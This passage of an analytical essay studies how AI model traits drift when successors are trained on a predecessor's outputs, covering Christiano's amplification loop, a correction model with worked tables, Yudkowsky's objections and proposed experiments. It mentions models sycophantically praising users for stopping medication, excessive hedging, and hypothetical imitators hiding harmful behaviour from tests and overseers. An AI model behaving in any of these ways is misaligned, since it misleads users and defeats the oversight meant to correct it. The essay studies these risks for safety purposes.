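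Sycophancy is a worrying exception among the restarted supervised chains. Some models became more sycophantic but remained fluent on the surface, even as they praised users for plans such as stopping their medication. Their praise was repetitive, but a casual reader might not have noticed anything wrong. A developer could also unintentionally weaken the deterrent by automatically filtering incoherent answers out of each generation's data, since the chain could then go on amplifying a trait in the answers that remained.

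### Decay and the prior

The decay in restarted chains looks like what iterated learning predicts. Every learner begins as the same initial model, so that model's tendencies form part of the learner's prior. In the supervised experiments, the initial models scored about 2 and 4.5 out of 100 for hopelessness before seed training. An installed trait should fade towards these low levels, and more slowly when more data passes between generations. Both patterns appeared in many of the chains.

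Bliss lasted for 20 generations in some chains, but it may have been weakening too slowly for the judge to detect. A trait that lost 0.5 per cent of its strength in every generation would still have about 90 per cent of it after 20 generations.

The amplified chains are harder to explain with the theory. If the prior contains almost no hopelessness, a chain that returns to it should not climb to scores between 83 and 99, but some chains did. Those chains ended in repeated phrases, so repetitive text may have been a second attractor for the models. Such text is easy to predict and therefore probably easy to learn. Guo and colleagues' chains also ended with forms such as "goed", which the initial model would almost never produce on its own. A model's behavior before the chain begins therefore only partly reveals its prior.

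Roe and colleagues also did not test an important prediction of *Bias Amplification in Language Model Evolution* (Ren, Guo and colleagues, 2024), that repeated training strengthens biases a model already has. They installed traits from outside, and the later learners in a restarted chain did not share them. Their finding that such traits seldom grow is therefore compatible with the prediction.

A more direct test would start without an installed trait and record which scores rose. Sycophancy would be a good trait to track, since the initial models already scored between 20 and 23 for it. Roe and colleagues also cite a study by Ze Wang and colleagues in which a political bias grew as GPT-2, a much older model, trained repeatedly on its own political documents.

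### What happens to good traits

All of these mechanisms can affect good traits as well as bad ones. If restarting allows a trained-in bliss or hopelessness to fade, it could also weaken a trained-in habit of admitting uncertainty. This risk depends largely on which model the developers restart from. If that model has already had safety training, each generation begins with the habits they want to keep. Otherwise, those habits have to be passed on through the data, and evidence that restarting removes unwanted traits is also evidence that it could remove wanted ones.

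Cloud and colleagues, in *Subliminal Learning* (2025), found that a teacher could pass a trait to a student through data unrelated to that trait when the two models shared a starting point. All models in a restarted chain share a starting point, so removing every visible sign of a bad trait from the training data may not stop the trait from passing between them. The same effect might help a good trait survive, but it is probably too weak to rely on, since traits often faded in Roe and colleagues' chains even when the data expressed them openly.

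Preference training could instead strengthen a good trait, but it might strengthen it too much. A model that learns in every round to be more cautious than the initial model could end up hedging answers that need no caution. Roe and colleagues list excessive hedging among the faults that human graders may reward.

Their result for bliss, where a few hundred answers were enough to preserve the trait, also depends on how often a trait can appear. They chose open-ended questions that left room for many traits, and a mystical tone can appear in almost any answer. But a habit such as asking before deleting files can appear only when a user's request involves deletion.

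Suppose that happens in one question out of 500, and each generation trains on 1,000 answers. Each training set will contain two relevant answers on average, but has a 14 per cent chance of containing none. Over ten generations, the chance that at least one model trains on no examples is about 77 per cent. In a restarted chain, that model would revert to the initial model's behaviour, and its successors would learn from its answers. The habit could then return only if something outside the data restored it, such as an amplified teacher that detected what was missing.

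## What follows for repeated distillation of an amplified system

The results on chains apply to Christiano's loop only as far as amplification fails to restore what distillation loses.

### The argument and its premises

The argument that successors will drift as chains of people do needs four premises:

1. Each successor learns from a finite sample of its teacher's output.
2. Its biases determine how it generalises from that sample.
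3. Successive models share those biases, so their errors point the same way.
4. Nothing restores what a model has lost.

If all four hold, drift keeps accumulating in a consistent direction, and after enough generations the successors will reflect their own biases more than the intentions of the people who started the chain.

The training sample is finite, though it may be huge. For sampling learners, its size affected only the speed of drift, and even a huge sample may contain few examples of a rare habit. Christiano and colleagues make the designer responsible for choosing the training questions. These have to cover every subquestion H might ask, and they also determine how the model allocates its capacity.

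It is also hard to deny that successors have biases, since a sample does not determine how a learner will generalise from it. *Marco-o1 v2* (2025) describes a case in ordinary distillation where small models learned from the written reasoning of a much larger one. They copied the form of long reasoning without its logic, and some never reached a final answer. A successor in Christiano's loop need not be smaller than its predecessor, but it has to do alone what its predecessor did with the help of many copies, so it may fall short in a similar way.

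Shared biases are most likely when every successor starts from the same initial weights. Changing the architecture or the training text makes them less likely, though perhaps not by much, because models trained on largely the same text probably have some biases in common.

The weakest of the four premises is that nothing restores a loss. Human chains kept improving when people could choose good teachers or check their work against the world, and H can do both for the successors. But H can't restore a property that nobody checks. The premise may therefore be false for a model's arithmetic and true for its tact, so the argument has to be judged separately for each property.

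### A model of loss and correction

A simple model, offered only as an illustration, shows how loss and correction combine. Let x be the strength of a property on a scale from 0 to 100, such as the percentage of relevant cases in which a model asks before deleting files. Amplification closes a fraction r of the gap between x and a target t, the level that H wants. Distillation keeps a fraction k of the result and moves the rest to an attractor a, the level that the successor's biases favour:

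Amplified system: y = x + r·(t − x)

Successor: x′ = k·y + (1 − k)·a

The chain comes to rest when the successor has the same level as its predecessor. Setting x′ equal to x and solving gives

x* = (k·r·t + (1 − k)·a) / (1 − k + k·r)

The resting point, x*, is a weighted average of the target and the attractor. With random variation added, the loop is still a Markov chain as long as H stays the same, but its stationary distribution now centres on x*. The learners' biases alone determine the outcome only if r is zero.

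Suppose the target is 100, the attractor is 0, k is 0.95 and the first model starts at the target.

| Share of the gap that amplification closes | After 1 round | After 10 | After 50 | Long run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 95 | 81 | 79 | 79 |
| 2% | 95 | 63 | 30 | 28 |
| None | 95 | 60 | 8 | 0 |

The three cases are identical after one round, because a model that starts at the target has no error for amplification to correct. Even after ten rounds, only a careful test would distinguish weak correction from none.

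One model can have properties of all three kinds. H may check every calculation, occasionally notice a missing caveat, and never think about how the model treats a confused user. Drift should then accumulate in the properties that amplification does not check. A checked ability that started far below its target would improve from round to round, and the model's average score across many tests could rise while its unchecked habits faded.

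Better imitation, like better checking, raises the long-run level. With r at 2 per cent, raising k from 0.95 to 0.99 increases that level from 28 to 66. A developer who can't find a way to check a property might therefore still preserve most of it by training on more examples of it.

### When the copies do the checking

Treating r as constant is reasonable when corrections come from H. If copies of the current model do the checking, r may change, because successive models that are losing a habit may also get worse at detecting the loss.

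Suppose that r is proportional to x, so that a model that has lost half of the habit corrects half as much of the gap. If r starts at 20 per cent, the chain settles at 74, slightly below the 79 it would reach if r stayed constant. If r starts at 5 per cent, a constant r would hold the habit at 49, but when r falls with x, the habit slowly declines to zero. The habit survives only if r starts above (1 − k)/k, which here is about 5.3 per cent. Prystawski and colleagues found a comparable threshold for communication between learners.

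If H eventually delegates more of the work to the model, this calculation is a reason to leave the checks that are hardest for the model until last. *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* describes a variant in which the amplified system also oversees the model whenever the training target changes. It adds that the amplified system need not always include an actual human. Without one, the overseer would consist of copies of the model it oversees, plus whatever imitates the human.

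### The experiments of 2018

Christiano and colleagues tested the loop on five puzzles, with a hand-written program as H and a small neural network as X. X had to apply a rearrangement of 64 items many times, work out the value of a variable defined in terms of other variables, add up a function's values over all inputs that matched a pattern, find the distance between two points in a graph, and find the root of a tree.

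The rearrangement task shows how X could learn without an answer key. To find where an item ends up after 20 rearrangements, H asks where it is after ten, then where the item in that position goes after ten more. X began by answering at random. It first learned the short cases that H could solve without help. H then used those answers to solve longer cases, which X also learned.

In all five tasks, the loop learned almost as quickly as a network trained directly on correct answers, though it used about twice as much computation per question. The loop needed between 6,000 and 24,000 queries to the program that played H, while the direct method needed tens of millions of correct answers.

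A chain that started from noise therefore ended close to the truth, the opposite of the drift in most human chains. Much of this is due to how H got its facts. When H asked a basic question, such as where a single rearrangement moves an item, it received the true answer rather than X's guess. In the distance task, H also checked X's suggestions against the real network. It collected two first steps, one of them sometimes a random neighbour, confirmed that both were possible, and then used X's distance estimates to choose between them. In the correction model's terms, r was large for the only property measured.

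X, the distilled model, was always less accurate than the amplified system it imitated. Errors could also build up within a single question, because an answer about 32 rearrangements depends on answers about 16. If each level of difficulty added a 1 per cent chance of error and needed two correct answers from the level below, accuracy would fall from 99 per cent at the first level to 73 per cent at the fifth. Christiano and colleagues describe the actual loss between levels as slight.

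In the experiment, X trained on a continuous stream of answers, using each about ten times before discarding it. The copies of X in the amplified system ran on an average of its recent weights, which seemed to make training more stable. The process was a continual chain with very small steps, so a run had no separate generations to count.

Christiano and colleagues acknowledge that their results don't show whether people can break real tasks into useful parts. The puzzles also didn't call for tact, caution or honesty, so the experiment could not test whether such qualities would survive. It did show that amplification can outweigh the loss from distillation when every round receives true facts and an exact rule for combining them.

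### Loops with a checker

*SAGE-32B* (2026) describes a method called "Distillation and Amplification", but the teacher is a separate DeepSeek model, so the student does not learn from an amplified version of itself. For every correct instruction to a software tool, the training data includes three faulty ones, such as a flight booking for a date in the past, and the student learns to label them as errors. In a chain of repeated distillation, a successor with this training might still be a better checker when its copies take part in the next round.

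*Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification* (Yi, Liu and colleagues, 2025) directly studies a repeated loop in which a model generates data, a verifier accepts or rejects each item, and the model retrains on the accepted items. The verifier can be a person or a stronger model, and its only feedback is yes or no.

For linear regression, Yi and colleagues proved that the model's estimate converges to the centre of the range that the verifier accepts as plausible. The verifier's strictness changes only how fast the estimate gets there. If the verifier is biased, early gains level off and may reverse. Filtering at first removes random error from the estimate, which can outweigh any bias it introduces, but the bias remains once little random error is left.

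This agrees with the correction model. Ordinary regression doesn't favour particular values, so distillation adds no bias and k is effectively 1. The formula then gives x* = t for any r above zero. With a biased learner, r also affects x*, so weak checking may do more lasting harm to a neural network than the regression theorem implies.

Yi and colleagues also trained an image generator on 500 handwritten digits and retrained it 40 times on its own output. With a verifier, its digits eventually looked comparable to those of a generator trained on all 60,000 real images, but without one they degraded badly. *Beyond Model Collapse* (2024) reports a similar contrast in a single generation of models doing arithmetic. A model trained on 10 million unchecked answers did worse than its teacher, even though it had seen 50 times as many examples, while a perfect verifier nearly doubled accuracy.

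Perfect verifiers exist for arithmetic but not for tact or caution. A developer who relies on an imperfect judge of caution should expect the models to learn the judge's idea of caution, including its mistakes. The models' outputs may also become less varied. Yi and colleagues cite theoretical work by Ferbach and colleagues in which repeatedly selecting the highest-scoring output maximised the score but eventually eliminated diversity.

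### Yudkowsky's objections and Christiano's replies

In the correction model, imperfect imitation causes a mild, predictable loss. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI safety researcher, questioned this assumption in a written exchange with Christiano. He accepted that an exact imitation of a good person would be as good as that person, but asked how fast this guarantee weakens as the imitation becomes less exact, both for imitations of people and for imitations of amplified systems that consist of imitations.

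Yudkowsky thought the answer depended on the kind of error. An imitation of Christiano that differed only in being slightly less intelligent would probably be safe. An imitation that merely passed for human in conversation might not be, since it could have any flaw that people fail to detect. He gave the example of a program that solves a Rubik's Cube but also manipulates the computer's memory to transmit phone signals. Testing whether it solves the cube would not reveal the signals.

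More exact imitation would reduce this danger but create another. Yudkowsky argued that imitating someone precisely takes more ability than outperforming them, just as a person is much smarter than a pocket calculator but can't imitate one without pencil and paper. Eli, a reader who summarised the exchange, wrote that very exact imitations would need enormous computing power and would already have to be superintelligent. If so, a developer would have to control a dangerous system before they could start using the method meant to produce safe ones.

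Christiano agreed that perfect imitation was implausible and said his scheme did not depend on it. He hoped to catch hidden flaws by having a more capable overseer examine the weaker model's internal workings, and by finding the situations where a model was most likely to behave badly. Imperfect imitations would still make many mistakes, but he wanted to train them so that lower ability did not lead to harmful aims. He conceded that if either kind of safeguard proved impossible, he would be largely convinced the approach was doomed.

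Yudkowsky also objected to amplification. He argued that a group of well-meaning people who each see only a fragment of a problem could carry out a harmful plan that none of them understands. Christiano replied that he was not assuming good parts always make a good whole. He thought harmful behaviour came from particular kinds of optimisation, and he wanted to make the system more capable without introducing them.

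Their disagreement is partly about where the attractor lies. Human chains moved towards simple and familiar material, and language models mostly drifted towards bland, short or repetitive text. This supports Yudkowsky's view that imitation errors aren't harmless noise, because they have a direction. It gives little support to the fear that these errors lead to concealed harmful aims, but it is also weak evidence against that fear, since almost none of the experiments looked for concealment. His point about undetectable flaws also applies to the correction model. If neither H nor the overseer can detect a property, r is zero for that property, however much computation amplification adds.

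Christiano proposed testing simple tasks on which the two of them would predict different results. In *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, Cohen and Hutter (2025) have since disputed several arguments, including some by Yudkowsky and Christiano, that a sufficiently advanced imitator of humans would threaten humanity's survival. Even if Cohen and Hutter are right about models that imitate people, a tenth successor imitates a system made largely of other models, and errors could accumulate across the successors before it.

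### A habit that spread between releases

Developers already train models on output from earlier ones, and OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes a habit that grew as the company did this. Its models increasingly mentioned goblins, gremlins and other creatures in their metaphors. Use of the word "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175 per cent after the launch of GPT-5.1, and the habit became more noticeable in later releases.

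The main cause was a reward meant to encourage an optional "Nerdy" personality. The reward favoured answers with creature words in 76.2 per cent of the datasets that OpenAI audited. The personality accounted for only 2.5 per cent of ChatGPT's responses but two-thirds of its mentions of goblins. During training, the habit also spread to answers without the personality, and some of the models' answers became data for further fine-tuning. OpenAI found many creature words in the fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5. That model launched without the Nerdy personality, yet it mentioned goblins more often than GPT-5.4 did.

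OpenAI's account does not separate the effect of reused answers from that of the reward, so it doesn't prove that imitation alone can amplify a habit. It better fits the results for preference training, in which traits grew because training repeatedly favoured them. OpenAI removed the reward and filtered the data, but GPT-5.5 had started training before anyone found the cause. The correction therefore came at least one generation late, even though a simple word search could find the habit. Missing caveats would probably take longer to notice because they leave no unusual word to search for.

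In *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026, Anthropic considers what might happen if models designed and trained their own successors. It warns that today's rare cases of misalignment could become more frequent and less well understood with each generation. It also says that models might find new solutions to alignment, or be wise enough to stop if they can't, and it doubts whether people will be able to tell which of these is happening. This process would be broader than distillation, because a model that chooses the training method could affect its successor in ways other than through its answers. Anthropic presents these outcomes as possibilities and does not claim to have measured such a trend.

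### How a developer's loop would differ

Drift may be smaller than in the experiments, most obviously because a developer might run only a few generations. The long-run columns of the table would then matter very little. Over ten generations, an unchecked property still loses 40 per cent of its strength at k = 0.95, but only 1 per cent at k = 0.999. Without an estimate of k, we can't tell whether ten generations would cause serious drift. With continuous training, even the number of generations is unclear.

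Developers also use far more data than any experimenter gave a human learner. In the fine-tuning chains, more data preserved traits better. Roe and colleagues saw diminishing returns with ten to a hundred times as many examples, but they warn that this may not apply to training at the scale of a frontier model.

Changing the architecture between generations could keep successors from sharing the same biases. If one successor tends to drop caveats and the next tends to add them, their errors partly cancel. But the change may also introduce a strong new bias, and it makes evidence from earlier generations less useful for predicting later ones. A developer who changes architectures should probably treat the next successor as the first generation of a new chain.

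Retained human data is perhaps the best protection for ordinary knowledge. If each new model learns from a large body of human text before it imitates its predecessor, that text can restore rare words and facts in every generation. It is less likely to restore an AI assistant's habits, such as when to ask before deleting a user's files, because people have written much less about them. The original examples of those habits have to stay in the training data too. For preference training, Roe and colleagues similarly suggest mixing in supervised training on a fixed, curated dataset. In the correction model, this would supply an r that did not fall as the models drifted.

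Developers can often use tests that the folk-tale chains lacked. For example, they can check whether a program runs, so a successor's code can improve even if imitation is lossy.

These differences weaken the prediction that every property will end up at the successors' prior, but they don't much affect the narrower prediction that rarely exercised behaviour that nobody checks will drift furthest unless developers deliberately keep examples of it.

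### Predictions and ways to test them

If the argument is right, rare behaviours and small qualifications should disappear first. Experimenters could test this by installing 20 simple habits in a model and choosing at random which ones come up often in the training questions. The choice should be random because habits that are already rare may also be harder to learn. If frequency made no difference over ten or more generations, the bottleneck would matter less than the chain experiments imply.

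Tests that compare a model only with its immediate predecessor will probably miss slow drift. Suppose a model asks before deleting files in 95 per cent of relevant cases, and the rate falls by half a percentage point with each successor. A developer would need about 31,000 test cases per model to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the first drop at the 5 per cent significance level. After ten such drops, about 430 per model would be enough to detect the total change. Developers should therefore compare each successor with the first model as well as with its immediate predecessor, on the same test questions. If later successors fell no further below the first model than the first successor did, drift would not be accumulating.

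Successors that start from the same initial model should make similar mistakes. Researchers could test this by running five chains from one initial model and five from different ones, then comparing which habits each chain loses. If the losses were random, the chains in the first group would be no more alike than those in the second. Similar mistakes would also make copies less useful as checkers. Anthropic estimates that automated review by Claude would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on its website. Ten independent reviewers that each caught a third of all faults would together miss fewer than 2 per cent, whereas ten copies that all missed the same faults would miss two-thirds.

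The correction model predicts that losses will collect where amplification does not check, and this prediction best separates it from a general fear of drift. To test it, experimenters could tell H to check a random half of the installed habits and ignore the rest. If both halves lasted equally well, either distillation would be losing very little or amplification would be restoring even the habits H was told to ignore. A parallel chain without amplification would show which explanation was right.

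Most of these experiments would also allow researchers to estimate r, k and a, provided they score the predecessor, the amplified system and the successor separately in every round. Suppose the target is 100 and two chains give these invented scores:

| | Predecessor | Amplified system | Successor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chain A | 60 | 70 | 66 |
| Chain B | 20 | 40 | 42 |

Amplification closes a quarter of the gap in both chains, so r is 0.25. The amplified systems differ by 30 points and their successors by 24, so k is 24/30, or 0.8. In chain A the successor's score gives 66 = 0.8 × 70 + 0.2 × a, so the attractor, a, is 50. The reasoning is the same as in the straight-line estimate of attractors in rewriting chains, except that it separates the effect of amplification from that of distillation.

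The formula then predicts that both chains will settle at 75. A developer who saw only the first round would see both models improve and might expect them to reach 100. The estimate also predicts that the models would fall to 50 if amplification stopped. Running the chains for another ten rounds and then switching amplification off would test both predictions. If the scores settled somewhere else, or the two chains settled at different scores, the correction model would be too simple for that property.
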